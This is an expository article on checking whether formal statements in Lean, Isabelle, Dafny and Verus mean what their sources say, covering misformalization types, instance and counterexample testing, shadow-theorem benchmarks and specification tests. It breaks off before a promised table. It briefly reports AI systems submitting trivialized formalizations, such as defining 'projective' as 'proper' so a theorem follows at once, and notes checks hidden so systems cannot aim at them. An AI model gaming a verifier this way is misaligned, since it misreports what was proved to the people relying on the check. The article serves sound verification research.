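# Checking that a formal statement says what was meant: test instances, back-translation, independent formalization and equivalence proofs

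## Formal statements and how they can say the wrong thing

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean and Isabelle, is a computer program that checks proofs. Its user writes a claim in a formal language, where every symbol has one fixed meaning, and then a proof of that claim. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Mathematicians use proof assistants for theorems, and engineers use related tools called program verifiers, such as Dafny, to prove that software meets its specification. Some researchers also write laws and regulations as formal rules, so that a computer can apply them or search them for contradictions.

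A *formal statement* is a claim written in a formal language. It nearly always translates a *source*, an existing text in ordinary language such as a theorem in a textbook, a comment on what a function should return, or a paragraph of a statute. Specialists used to do this translation, but language models now do much of it, which is called *autoformalization*. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means exactly what its source means. A *misformalization* is a well-formed statement that means something else. Proof assistants cannot distinguish the two because the source is not part of their input. People therefore check faithfulness by trying the statement on concrete cases, translating it back into ordinary language, formalizing the same source several times independently, or proving the resulting versions equivalent.

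### What a proof assistant checks

Lean first checks the statement alone. Every name in it must refer to something, and every function must receive the kind of object it expects; a statement that meets these conditions "typechecks". Lean then checks the proof, which users mostly write with tactics, commands that search for proof steps automatically. According to the Lean language reference, each tactic produces a proof term, an explicit record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel does nothing except check these terms. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot get a false theorem past the kernel, but it can occasionally keep a theorem from reaching the kernel at all. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20 that let Lean report success on proofs the kernel had never checked.

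Lean's developers offer increasingly strict checks on whether a theorem has a valid proof, a question their manual separates from what the theorem means. The simplest check is a pair of blue check marks in the editor. Next is a command that lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, including the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean users write where a proof is still missing. A separate tool replays stored proofs through the kernel. The strictest check, for cases where somebody may be cheating, is a program named comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed environment and confirms that the proved statement matches a trusted copy. Even comparator assumes that the trusted copy contains no mistakes.

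### One theorem in three versions

The extreme value theorem is a standard result of first-year analysis: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. "Attains its maximum" means that at some point of the set the function is at least as large as at every other point. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, wrote three Lean versions of this sentence to motivate a method for certifying formal statements. In Lean's usual symbols, version A reads:

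```
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The brackets hold the objects and the hypotheses, and the claim follows the last colon.

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `K : Set ℝ` | K is a set of real numbers |
| `hK : IsCompact K` | K is compact (`hK` is only a label for this hypothesis) |
| `hne : K.Nonempty` | K has at least one element |
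| `f : ℝ → ℝ` | f is a function from the real numbers to the real numbers |
| `hf : ContinuousOn f K` | f is continuous on K |
| `:` after the last bracket | then the following holds |
| `∃ x ∈ K,` | there is an x in K such that |
| `∀ y ∈ K,` | for every y in K |
| `f y ≤ f x` | f of y is at most f of x |

Version A is the faithful one. Version B lacks the hypothesis that K is nonempty:

```
theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
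    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it because it has no points where continuity could fail. Version B therefore implies that the empty set has a member, so version B is false.

Version C has all the hypotheses, with the two quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") in the opposite order:

```
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
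    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In words, for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) is at most f(x). Here x may depend on y, so the proof can take x to be y. The claim therefore holds for any function on any set, without compactness or continuity.

All three versions typecheck. A person or program that tries to prove B will fail, and may notice why. But C has a valid proof, which the kernel accepts, and as Mohammad and Sheikh point out, a successful proof doesn't distinguish C from A. A reader who sees only that Lean has verified "the extreme value theorem" would wrongly conclude that Lean had checked a proof of that theorem.

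A formal statement is faithful to its source under a particular reading, and sometimes more than one reading is possible. Calling A faithful assumes that the set in the English sentence is nonempty. The sentence does not say this, so version B is closer to its literal wording, but mathematicians supply the condition without noticing. A also covers only the real line, which suits a first analysis course, but a topologist might read "compact set" far more generally and consider A only a special case.

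The source text can also contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the English text of one ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solutions of an equation, so even a perfect translation would be a false theorem.

### Common errors

Several groups have catalogued how translations go wrong, among them *CriticLean* (2025), whose guide to errors covers the misuse of concepts, and *FormalRx* (2026), which has a finer list for Lean. The common kinds are these:

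- A dropped hypothesis: version B omits that K is nonempty.
- An added hypothesis: an early Lean version of Erdős Problem 124, a question in number theory, carried a condition that nobody had intended.
- A dropped part of the claim: an Olympiad problem asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, and the Lean version contains only the inequality.
- A changed domain: the source speaks of positive integers and the formal statement of natural numbers, which in Lean include 0.
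- Swapped quantifiers: version C.
- Contradictory hypotheses: a statement assumes that no number below N is a period of a repeating word, although 0 always counts as one.
- A wrong definition: "locally uniform convergence" becomes pointwise convergence, a weaker property.
- A library convention: in Lean's natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0.

The last kind comes from Lean's conventions for undefined cases. Lean requires every operation to return a value, so its developers chose values for cases that would otherwise have none. Lean's manual defines subtraction on natural numbers as "truncated at 0", and in the standard mathematical library 1/0 and the square root of −1 are both 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares the set of numbers of the form a² + 1 with the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. The correct answer is that the second set contains the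 first. For b = 1, ordinary arithmetic gives 1 − 4 + 5 = 2, but Lean evaluates 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5. It also gets 5 for b = 2 and b = 3, so 2 is missing from the second set but is still in the first (a = 1), and the formal statement is false.

Errors can also combine. Another FormalMath problem has a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose index divides n add up to 2^n. The Lean version also requires this for n = 0. Lean's library assigns no divisors to 0, so the sum is 0, while 2^0 is 1. No sequence meets the condition, and since anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, the theorem is trivially true.

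A faithful formal statement sometimes needs an impossible hypothesis. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had a model translate an Olympiad problem about proving that a certain function does not exist. The model's Isabelle version correctly assumes that such a function exists and has a contradiction as its conclusion.

A wrong definition is easy to overlook because it sits outside the theorem, which can look correct on its own. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind hosts, once contained a definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients. It required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. Every coefficient above the polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified.

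Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, while adding one or dropping part of the conclusion makes it weaker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group dropped hypotheses and dropped conclusions together as omissions, which they say typically make a problem easier. That is true of the missing equality case, but not of a dropped hypothesis, which leaves the prover with less to work from. One of their examples is an exercise on linear maps from a finite-dimensional space, whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". They call the condition essential, but with the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, the result holds in every dimension. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the exercise. It is still a misformalization by the strict definition, but it does little harm.

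*Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that its maintainers had fixed. In 140, the translator had misrepresented the source, for instance with a wrong quantifier or a forgotten hypothesis. In 103, the translator had overlooked how Lean treats some type or operation. Unstated conventions in the source caused 23, errors in the source caused 16, and syntax slips such as a misplaced bracket caused 9. The proportions may differ among errors that nobody has caught.

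### Three comparisons

When somebody reports having checked a formal statement, it matters what they compared it with.

Comparing the formal statement with its source checks faithfulness directly. Because the source is prose, no proof can settle whether the two agree. That judgment is made by people or by a *model judge*, a language model asked whether the two agree. Testing the statement on concrete cases is also a comparison with the source, since somebody has to read the source to know what result each test should give.

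A proof assistant can help compare a formal statement with a *reference*, a formal statement already trusted as faithful, because both are formal. Two faithful statements need not look alike. For example, the ProofNet benchmark originally spelled out "perfect set" as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, and a later edition used a definition from Lean's library. A mathematician treats the two as interchangeable, but a Lean user has to prove that they agree. The comparison can be no more reliable than the reference, which someone had to compare with the source. A new theorem usually has no reference.

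The remaining option is to compare the statement with another untrusted version, such as the output of a second model. If the two differ in meaning, at least one is unfaithful, but the comparison does not show which. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two translators who both forget the empty set will both write version B.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an unfaithful statement or a pair of statements that are not equivalent, and a *false rejection* when it fails a faithful statement or an equivalent pair. *Precision* is the share of accepted items that are faithful or equivalent. *Recall* is the share of faithful or equivalent items that the check accepts. Neither number means much alone. For example, a check that accepts everything has perfect recall.

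In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had an automated judge and human experts assess one model's translations of competition problems. On the test problems, the judge accepted 97.5% of the translations, while the experts accepted 62.7%. If both figures refer to the same outputs, the judge's precision was at most 64%, and it accepted at least nine in ten of the unfaithful translations.

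How far to trust an accepted statement also depends on something outside the check: the share of unfaithful statements before anyone checked. Let p be that share, r the recall, and a the share of unfaithful statements that the check lets through. Then

precision = r(1 − p) / (r(1 − p) + ap)

Suppose that a check accepts 90% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones, and give it 1,000 statements.

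| Unfaithful before the check | Accepted | Unfaithful among the accepted | Rejected | Faithful among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 892 | 1 | 108 | 99 |
| 200 | 740 | 20 | 260 | 80 |
| 750 | 300 | 75 | 700 | 25 |

Every row uses the same check. With 750 bad statements, a quarter of the statements it accepts are wrong. With 10, nearly all the statements it accepts are correct, but more than nine in ten of its rejections are mistakes because so few statements are bad.

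The shares of unfaithful statements found in practice vary about as widely. In 2022 Wu and colleagues judged 38 of 150 translations by Codex, an OpenAI model, to be perfect. Some of the failures had syntax or type errors, which Isabelle would have rejected. Mohammad and Sheikh put the share of unfaithful statements at 19% for a recent model on graduate-level analysis. Published collections can contain unfaithful statements even after expert review. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14.

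Some studies measure how well a check finds faults, so they reverse the terms and count a bad statement as a "positive". Ammanamanchi and colleagues, for example, asked language models whether each of 92 problems contained each of six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Those rates and its overall accuracy of 54.6% imply that about 15% of the 552 questions concerned a real error and that the model wrongly reported an error in roughly half of the rest.

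## Testing a mathematical statement on instances and required consequences

A theorem about all nonempty compact sets also applies to the interval [0, 1] and to the set {5}. If a formal version fails for one such set, it is false. The source is normally a true theorem, so the mistake probably lies in the translation. Substituting concrete objects for the variables is therefore an easy way to find misformalizations.

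### Running the tests

1. For each variable, choose an ordinary value, a value at the edge of what the hypotheses allow, and a degenerate value such as 0, the empty set or a constant function.
2. Decide from the source alone what should happen in each case.
3. Substitute the values into the formal statement, and prove the result or its negation in the proof assistant.
4. Find one object that satisfies all the hypotheses together, and prove that it does.

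Version B of the extreme value theorem, which lacks the hypothesis that K is nonempty, fails at the degenerate value of K. This Lean proof refutes it:

```
example : ¬ ∀ (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ), IsCompact K → ContinuousOn f K →
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨x, hx, _⟩ := h ∅ (fun _ => 0) isCompact_empty (continuousOn_empty _)
  exact hx
```

The first two lines are the negation of version B (`¬` means "not"). The proof assumes B under the name `h` and applies it to the empty set `∅` and the constant function 0. This gives a point x and a proof `hx` that x belongs to the empty set, which is a contradiction. Only the empty set works as K here, because B is true for every nonempty set.

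The equation n − 1 + 1 = n holds for every integer, but a translator who declares n to be a natural number gets a false statement. Lean evaluates the natural-number subtraction 0 − 1 as 0, so the left side is 1 when n = 0. The equation holds for every other n. The translator can add the hypothesis that n is at least 1 or make n an integer, and which is right depends on the source.

If the source is true and its translation lacks one hypothesis, any counterexample to the translation must violate that hypothesis, since otherwise it would also refute the source. A tester can therefore choose test values by taking each of the source's hypotheses in turn and looking for an object that violates only that hypothesis. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a translation of the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The translation omitted the word "closed", and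 the function 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1 refuted it. *Learning to Disprove* (2026), which trains language models to find counterexamples, contains an exercise that removes the hypothesis x(13) ≠ 420 from a theorem about a sequence, and the counterexample has x(13) = 420.

Step 4 finds contradictory hypotheses. For version A, the interval from 0 to 1 and the function f(x) = x satisfy them all. This step would have caught the FormalMath problem whose condition at n = 0 no sequence can meet. The object that satisfies the hypotheses should also be one that the source's author would recognise as typical, because hypotheses that only the empty set satisfies are nearly as useless as contradictory ones. If the theorem is that no object of some kind exists, its full set of hypotheses should be contradictory, so the tester can set aside the assumption that the theorem refutes and check that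 the others can hold together.

### Why version C passes

Version C, with the quantifiers swapped, passes all of these tests because it is true and has the same hypotheses as version A. Mohammad and Sheikh point out that tests on instances catch false statements but cannot distinguish a true statement with the wrong meaning from the intended one. The same problem arises with any translation that is weaker than its source.

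Testing the parts of the statement separately catches some of these errors. The conclusion of the extreme value theorem is that f attains its maximum on K, which is not so for every f and K. The function f(x) = x has no largest value on the open interval from 0 to 1, because every point of the interval has a larger one beside it. Version A's conclusion is false for this pair, as it should be. Version C's conclusion is true, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it (`Set.Ioo 0 1` is the open interval):

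```
example : ∀ y ∈ Set.Ioo (0 : ℝ) 1, ∃ x ∈ Set.Ioo (0 : ℝ) 1, y ≤ x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl y⟩
```

In software testing, this is called a *negative test*, a case that the formal text must rule out. A *positive test*, a case that it must allow, checks the hypotheses in the same way. Suppose the source states the extreme value theorem for compact sets, but a translator writes it only for closed intervals. The union of [0, 1] and [2, 3] is compact, so the source covers it, but it does not satisfy the formal hypothesis.

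Neither test finds a missing equality case. Suppose a competition problem claims that an inequality holds for all positive a, b and c, with equality only when a = b = c. Both claims are true of every triple, so no triple can reveal that a formal statement omits the equality claim. The tester has to check instead whether that claim follows from the formal statement.

### Searching for counterexamples automatically

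Plausible, a testing library for Lean, generates random inputs for a theorem and uses them to try to refute it. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes this process and presents a system that runs its tests on Plausible. A search through small numbers soon reaches n = 0, which refutes n − 1 + 1 = n.

*SeQLean* (2026), a tool for proving that two database queries always return the same result, adapts Plausible to databases. It generates many small databases rather than a few large ones. When the two queries disagree on one of them, it shrinks that database to a minimal example that a person can read. Plausible reports a failure only together with a proof that the property fails. SeQLean also accepts a counterexample from a person or a language model and has Lean check it. Similarly, Learning to Disprove uses one model to propose a counterexample in ordinary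 language and a second to write a Lean proof that the counterexample is correct. Lean rejects incorrect counterexamples, so the first model doesn't have to be reliable.

Isabelle has two generators of this kind. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), an account of Isabelle's development, describes Quickcheck, which runs automatically and interrupts the user when it finds a counterexample. In the paper's example, the counterexample is a pair of one-element lists. Such lists refute, for instance, the claim that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the original order. Nitpick, the other generator, translates the statement into a problem for a Boolean satisfiability solver and looks for a small finite structure in which the statement fails, so it can also handle some definitions that a computer cannot execute.

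A search that finds nothing may have tested very little. Four limits matter for checking translations:

- **Rare hypotheses.** Random values mostly violate the hypotheses of a conditional theorem, and then the theorem holds for them trivially. A random list of twenty numbers is almost never sorted, so random lists hardly test a theorem about sorted lists. The user has to supply a generator that produces only suitable values. Isabelle's developers also added symbolic search, which leaves parts of a value open until the statement depends on them.
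- **Existence claims.** To refute "there is an i such that...", Plausible would have to try every i. The program-synthesis system gets around this in part by looking for an inequality that limits i, proving that the limit holds, and then trying all the values below it.
- **Undecidable conditions.** Plausible needs a way to sample each variable and to decide each condition. No general procedure decides whether a set of real numbers is compact, so version B needs a human tester or a model that can write the proof.
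- **Empty statements.** *FVSpec* (2026), a benchmark that turns tests of Python functions into Lean theorems, found that its pipeline sometimes produced a theorem equating a function's output with `()`. That is the only value of the output type, so the theorem holds for every such function, and Plausible passes it.

The method suits statements about whole numbers best. *OEIS Open* (2026) measures how many conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences language models can prove or disprove, starting from 500 that a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. It argues that such conjectures are relatively unlikely to be misformalized because they involve only integers and elementary operations. This is a reasonable expectation, but it was not measured. Statements about integers are especially prone to errors such as subtraction that stops at 0 and sequences that start at the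 wrong index, though a search over small values finds many of them.

### Testing definitions with example lemmas

Substituting values helps little when the doubt concerns a definition several layers below the theorem. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is an example. The mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had found, and about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists finished a Lean proof on July 14, 2022. The formal statement is two lines long but depends on several thousand definitions.

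Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain how the project, which they led, tried to convince readers that those definitions were right. The theorem is that certain groups, written Ext, are all zero. Dishonest contributors could have made it trivial by defining Ext to be zero in every case, and a subtle mistake in the definition could have had the same effect.

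They answered with a folder of short lemmas about the objects in the theorem, which they compare to a software test suite. For example, they proved that Lean's real numbers form a conditionally complete linearly ordered field, and that the group Ext¹(ℤ/nℤ, ℤ/nℤ) is isomorphic to ℤ/nℤ, the integers modulo n. For n = 2 that group has two elements, so the lemma rules out a definition that makes Ext zero. Commelin and Topaz call the reasoning a "Duck Test", meaning that an object that behaves like Ext in every familiar respect is probably Ext. A reader can check the lemmas without unfolding thousands of definitions.

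The lemma about the real numbers determines them completely, because all conditionally complete linearly ordered fields are isomorphic. The lemma about Ext is weaker, since it fixes only one family of values. The Ext lemma can also be misstated, because it holds only for positive n. For n = 0, ℤ/nℤ is the group of all integers, whose Ext¹ with itself is zero.

The project's contributors could write such lemmas before the definition existed. They declared Ext with the placeholder `sorry` in place of its definition. They then stated that Ext⁰ should agree with the group of maps between two objects and that certain sequences of Ext groups should be exact, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Next they had to find a definition for which they could prove those lemmas. When they later replaced it with a more general one, Lean flagged every proof that no longer worked.

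While a conjecture is still open, its definitions can be tested by proving other statements that use them. *Formal Conjectures* therefore includes solved variants of its open problems, and its maintainers welcome proofs or counterexamples under 25 to 50 lines that test the definitions. Such a test would have exposed the faulty definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients, because nobody could have proved that 1 + x satisfies it.

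### Shadow theorems

Testing consequences can catch the missing equality case. If a claim S follows from the intended statement T, it must also follow from every faithful version of T. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates this test and calls S a *shadow* of T. A set of shadows is *complete* if the shadows together imply T. A submitted statement passes if it implies every shadow (the forward checks) and the shadows together imply it (the backward check). If the set is complete, a statement that passes is equivalent to T.

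Take the theorem that a natural number n is even if and only if n² is even. It has two natural shadows: if n is even then n² is even, and if n² is even then n is even. Suppose that the submitted theorem has the name `main`. The forward checks in Lean are

```
example (n : ℕ) : Even n → Even (n ^ 2) := by exact (main n).mp
example (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2) → Even n := by exact (main n).mpr
```

where `.mp` and `.mpr` extract the two directions of an "if and only if". The proof that the shadow set is complete puts them together again:

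```
example (h₁ : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → Even (n ^ 2))
    (h₂ : ∀ n : ℕ, Even (n ^ 2) → Even n) :
    ∀ n : ℕ, Even n ↔ Even (n ^ 2) := fun n => ⟨h₁ n, h₂ n⟩
```

A submission that contains only the first direction is too weak to imply the second shadow, so it fails a forward check. A submission that drops a hypothesis or adds a conclusion is stronger than the shadows justify, so it should fail the backward check.

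ShadowBench contains 178 problems at postgraduate to research level from eight areas of mathematics. For each one, a system has to translate a theorem and its proof from ordinary language into Lean. Five mathematicians reviewed the problems. A language model, Qwen3-235B, drafted the shadows and the checking proofs from the reference, and Lean confirmed that each set was complete. The first draft was complete for 85% of the problems, and an expert guided the model through the rest. The work took about 10 minutes per problem on average. The checks stay hidden from the systems under test, which could otherwise aim at the checks instead of the theorem.

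The best system was Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Numina-Lean-Agent, a set of tools for searching for and compiling proofs. Lean accepted its statement and proof for 110 problems (61.8%), and 20 of these (11.2% of all problems) passed the shadow checks in both directions. Of the other 90, 20 passed only the backward check, 5 passed only the forward checks, and 65 passed neither.

Some of the failures were false definitions of the kind Commelin and Topaz had worried about. Two Claude models had to formalize a theorem of algebraic geometry about projective maps, and both defined "projective" as "proper", a weaker property. The theorem that projective maps are proper then followed immediately. In another case, a system had to prove Brahmagupta's formula, which gives the area of a quadrilateral inscribed in a circle from the lengths of its sides. Its theorem never mentioned the area of a quadrilateral.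 It assumed a trigonometric formula for a number K and derived Brahmagupta's expression from that.

### Agreement with experts

Han and colleagues compared several automatic checks with the verdicts of two mathematics experts on the compiled outputs of six systems. The published rates imply that the experts accepted 43 of 242 outputs, and the table gives the other counts calculated from those rates. BEq+, an older check, uses Lean's automation to try to prove the submitted statement equivalent to a reference.

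| Check | Accepted of 43 faithful | Accepted of 199 unfaithful | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and proof compile | 43 | 199 | 17.8% |
| BEq+ | 8 | 12 | 80.6% |
| Shadow checks | 40 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 82.2% |

The last row is included because agreement is misleading when most outputs are unfaithful. A program that rejected every output would have agreed with the experts more often than BEq+ did. The acceptance counts are better evidence for the shadow checks, which accepted 40 of the 43 faithful outputs and none of the 199 others. If those 199 are typical, the true rate of false acceptance is probably below about 1.5%. All three false rejections occurred because the submission named its auxiliary definitions differently from the reference or declared one in another form.

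The best system was not among the six, so the experts did not judge its outputs. Han and colleagues also applied the method to ProofNet, a benchmark of shorter undergraduate theorems, where the shadow checks matched every expert verdict on about 90 outputs from one small model.

### Whether the checking proofs use the submitted statement

Both shadows in the example about even numbers are well-known theorems. Lean's automation could prove them without `main`, since any true statement implies any other true statement, and a check that allowed such proofs would accept every submission. ShadowBench prevents this by fixing the proofs in advance and requiring each forward proof to use the submitted theorem by name. The single command `exact` suffices for 77.1% of the checking proofs. For example, `exact (main n).mp` compiles only if `main` provides the implication being checked.

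The protection has gaps, which Han and colleagues partly acknowledge. One of their forward proofs, for the theorem that finite maps are projective, uses and tests only the definition of "finite", so it cannot test the submitted theorem. They also warn that a badly chosen shadow may follow from the hypotheses alone, which would make the check empty, and they leave the benchmark's designer to rule this out.

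The backward direction is less clear. By their definition, the shadows must imply the submitted statement. But the backward proof in their worked example, like the one above, proves the reference's conclusion, and the prompt that produces such proofs forbids mentioning the submitted theorem. Such a proof shows that the shadow set is complete but does not test a submission. Their examples do not show how the evaluator replaces the reference's conclusion with the submitted statement.

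Fixed proofs can also fail on correct statements, because they depend on a statement's form as well as its meaning. The theorem "n is odd if and only if n² is odd" is equivalent to the one about even numbers, but `exact (main n).mp` does not compile with the odd version. Han and colleagues reduce this problem by writing several versions of each proof. If those all fail, Qwen3-235B tries to prove that the submission's declarations match the reference's.

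One of their case studies seems to be an error of this sort. In the intended lemma, the integral of a function f times the factor exp(−‖v‖²/c) tends to the integral of f as c grows. In the reference, the factor is written as a complex number and f takes values in a complex vector space. A system submitted the same lemma with a real factor and a real vector space, and for any measure instead of the standard one. The forward check failed, and Han and colleagues classify the submission as a weakening. But the factor is a real number in both versions, and every complex vector space is also a real one, so the submitted lemma appears to cover the intended case and more. It may still count as unfaithful because it is too general, but the backward check should have caught that error, and the submission passed it.

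The aggregate results also support this. For every system that Han and colleagues break down, the average share of forward checks passed equals, to the printed decimal, the share of problems on which every forward check passed. So submissions passed either all the forward checks for a problem or none. If systems often dropped one of several conclusions and the checks measured only implication, some submissions would have passed only some of the checks. The all-or-none pattern makes little difference to a pass or fail verdict, but it makes it hard to tell from the failed checks what went wrong.

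### Errors in the reference

Lean verifies that the shadows are equivalent to the reference, so they share its mistakes. If the reference lacks a hypothesis, the checks reject a faithful submission and accept one that repeats the error. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference statement. They left 31% of the problems out of the ProofNet test because earlier work had found their references faulty. The checks' agreement with experts offers some reassurance about the references, since the experts compared each submission with the source, and a wrong reference would tend to make the checks and the experts disagree. But this applies only to problems for which at least one system produced output that compiled, and few systems did so on the hardest problems.

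### Dependent theorems as tests

In existing Lean projects, the required consequences of a theorem include the later theorems whose proofs use it. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) used these later theorems as tests in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*. They had a model rewrite a theorem from a description in ordinary language, then replaced the original with the result under the same name and recompiled everything that depended on it. In their example, the theorem is a + b = b + a and the model writes a + b = a + b. Lean accepts the tautology, but a later theorem that needs to swap the two terms no longer compiles.

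The benchmark has 2,206 theorems from five Lean projects, with an average of 41 dependent theorems each. Given the proof in ordinary language and a dependent theorem, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a theorem that compiled in 80.3% of cases and one that passed the tests from all its dependent theorems in 38.9%.

This method needs no expert to write shadows, but it has no backward check, and the dependents may use only part of a theorem. If later proofs use an inequality but never its equality case, a version without the equality case passes. The method probably also often rejects correct statements. The dependents' proofs rely on the order of the original theorem's arguments, so an equivalent theorem with two hypotheses exchanged can break them. Kim and colleagues count every such failure as an error of meaning. On the harder part of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate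 fell from about 70% for theorems with two dependents to nearly zero for those with five or more. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that each further dependent is a real test of meaning, but each also adds a place where a harmless difference in form can break a proof. The method also can't be applied to a theorem that nothing depends on yet, which is the case for most new results.

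## Testing a program specification on inputs and outputs

A program specification usually has a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which defines the correct outputs for each of those inputs. Verifiers such as Dafny try to prove that a program returns a correct output for every valid input. A tester can also try out the specification itself on concrete values. This is easier than testing a theorem statement in one respect, because program descriptions often come with example inputs and outputs.

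### The maximum of a list

Suppose that the source is "return the maximum of a list of integers" and that a model translates it into Dafny as follows:

```
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= m
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list has at least one element. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that the result m is at least every element. For the list [1, 4, 2], this postcondition correctly accepts 4, but it also accepts 9, which is also at least every element. A program that finds the maximum and then adds 5 meets the specification, and Dafny would verify it. The translator left out the clause `ensures m in s`, which means that the result occurs in the list.

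Here 4 is a positive test and 9 a negative one. Both kinds are needed, because a postcondition that accepts every output passes all positive tests, and one that accepts no output passes all negative tests. A translator can easily write a postcondition that accepts no output by adding the missing clause but typing `<` for `<=`. The result must then be an element of the list that is greater than every element, including itself. This postcondition passes every negative test but fails the positive test with 4.

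The choice of wrong output also matters. A maximum must be at least as large as every element, which 2 violates, and it must occur in the list, which 9 violates. The incomplete postcondition already rejects 2, so testing with 2 would not have revealed the missing requirement. As with the hypotheses of a theorem, the tester should pick, for each requirement, an output that violates only that one.

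The precondition also needs both kinds of test, though its errors have the opposite effects. If the translator forgets to exclude the empty list, the complete postcondition requires an element of an empty list, which no program can return. If the translator allows only lists of positive numbers, Dafny will verify a program that starts from 0 and keeps the largest number it finds, even though that program returns 0 for [−3, −1].

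| Test | Example | What can happen if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, input | [−3, −1] is allowed | The proof does not cover some valid inputs |
| Negative, input | the empty list is ruled out | A correct program fails to verify |
| Positive, output | 4 is allowed for [1, 4, 2] | A correct program fails to verify |
| Negative, output | 9 is ruled out for [1, 4, 2] | A wrong program verifies |

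Many papers use the words "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but in opposite senses. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a postcondition is sound if it rejects all wrong outputs and complete if it accepts all correct ones. In *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025), a postcondition is sound if correct programs satisfy it and complete if it exposes every buggy program. The first version of `Max` is therefore complete but unsound in the first sense, and sound but incomplete in the second. In both papers, a sound precondition is one that admits no invalid input. It is safer to call a postcondition too weak if it accepts a wrong output and too strong if it rejects a correct one.

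### Running a test on a specification that is not a program

A computer cannot simply run a postcondition on an input if it contains phrases such as "for every integer" or refers to ghost variables, which exist only for the proof. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed testing such postconditions symbolically, by having the verifier reason about the concrete test values.

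In Dafny the test can be a call followed by an assertion:

```
method TestMax() {
  var m := Max([1, 4, 2]);
  assert m == 4;
}
```

When Dafny checks a call, it uses only the called method's pre- and postcondition, not its body. The incomplete postcondition implies only that m is at least 4, so the assertion fails. This one assertion tests whether the postcondition excludes 9 and every other wrong output for the list.

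An assertion can fail even when the specification is correct, because Dafny's automatic prover sometimes misses a step. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), Dafny can verify a test that 10 is not prime only after a hint that 10 is divisible by 2. More than half of the paper's 110 programs needed hints, often in the test code.

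Agarwal and colleagues deal with this problem by trying to prove both answers. Their specifications are for Verus, a verifier for programs in the Rust language. Each test goes through these steps:

1. Insert the concrete input and output into the file that contains the specification.
2. Ask Verus to prove that the specification accepts them.
3. Ask Verus to prove that the specification rejects them.
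4. If both proofs fail, compile the specification into ordinary Rust code and run it on the values.

The compiler turns "for every i" into a loop, so i needs lower and upper limits. For `Max`, the loop would compare each of the three elements with 9 and return "true", the wrong answer. If the compiled code runs out of time or memory, the test stays undecided. Verus could settle many precondition tests by proof, but postconditions often needed step 4.

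Verus can also produce a proof that the compiled code matches the specification, but Agarwal and colleagues switched this off because the proof sometimes fails for technical reasons. A faithful specification also fails if the compiler can't handle it. This probably doesn't distort the results much, since for at least 86% of their problems at least one model wrote a specification that compiled and passed every test.

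### Negative tests from programming contests

Positive tests are easy to collect, because running any working program produces them. Agarwal and colleagues found negative tests on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. After a contestant's program passes the official tests, other contestants can attempt a "hack" by submitting an input meant to make it fail. If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, it becomes a negative test of the precondition. If the input is valid and the program's answer is wrong, the input and answer become a negative test of the postcondition. If the answer is correct, they become a positive test.

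The resulting benchmark has 581 problems, with an average of 158 positive and 76 negative tests each. A model receives the problem in English with three positive sample tests, and can run Verus as often as its budget allows. The last column below is calculated from the published pass rates.

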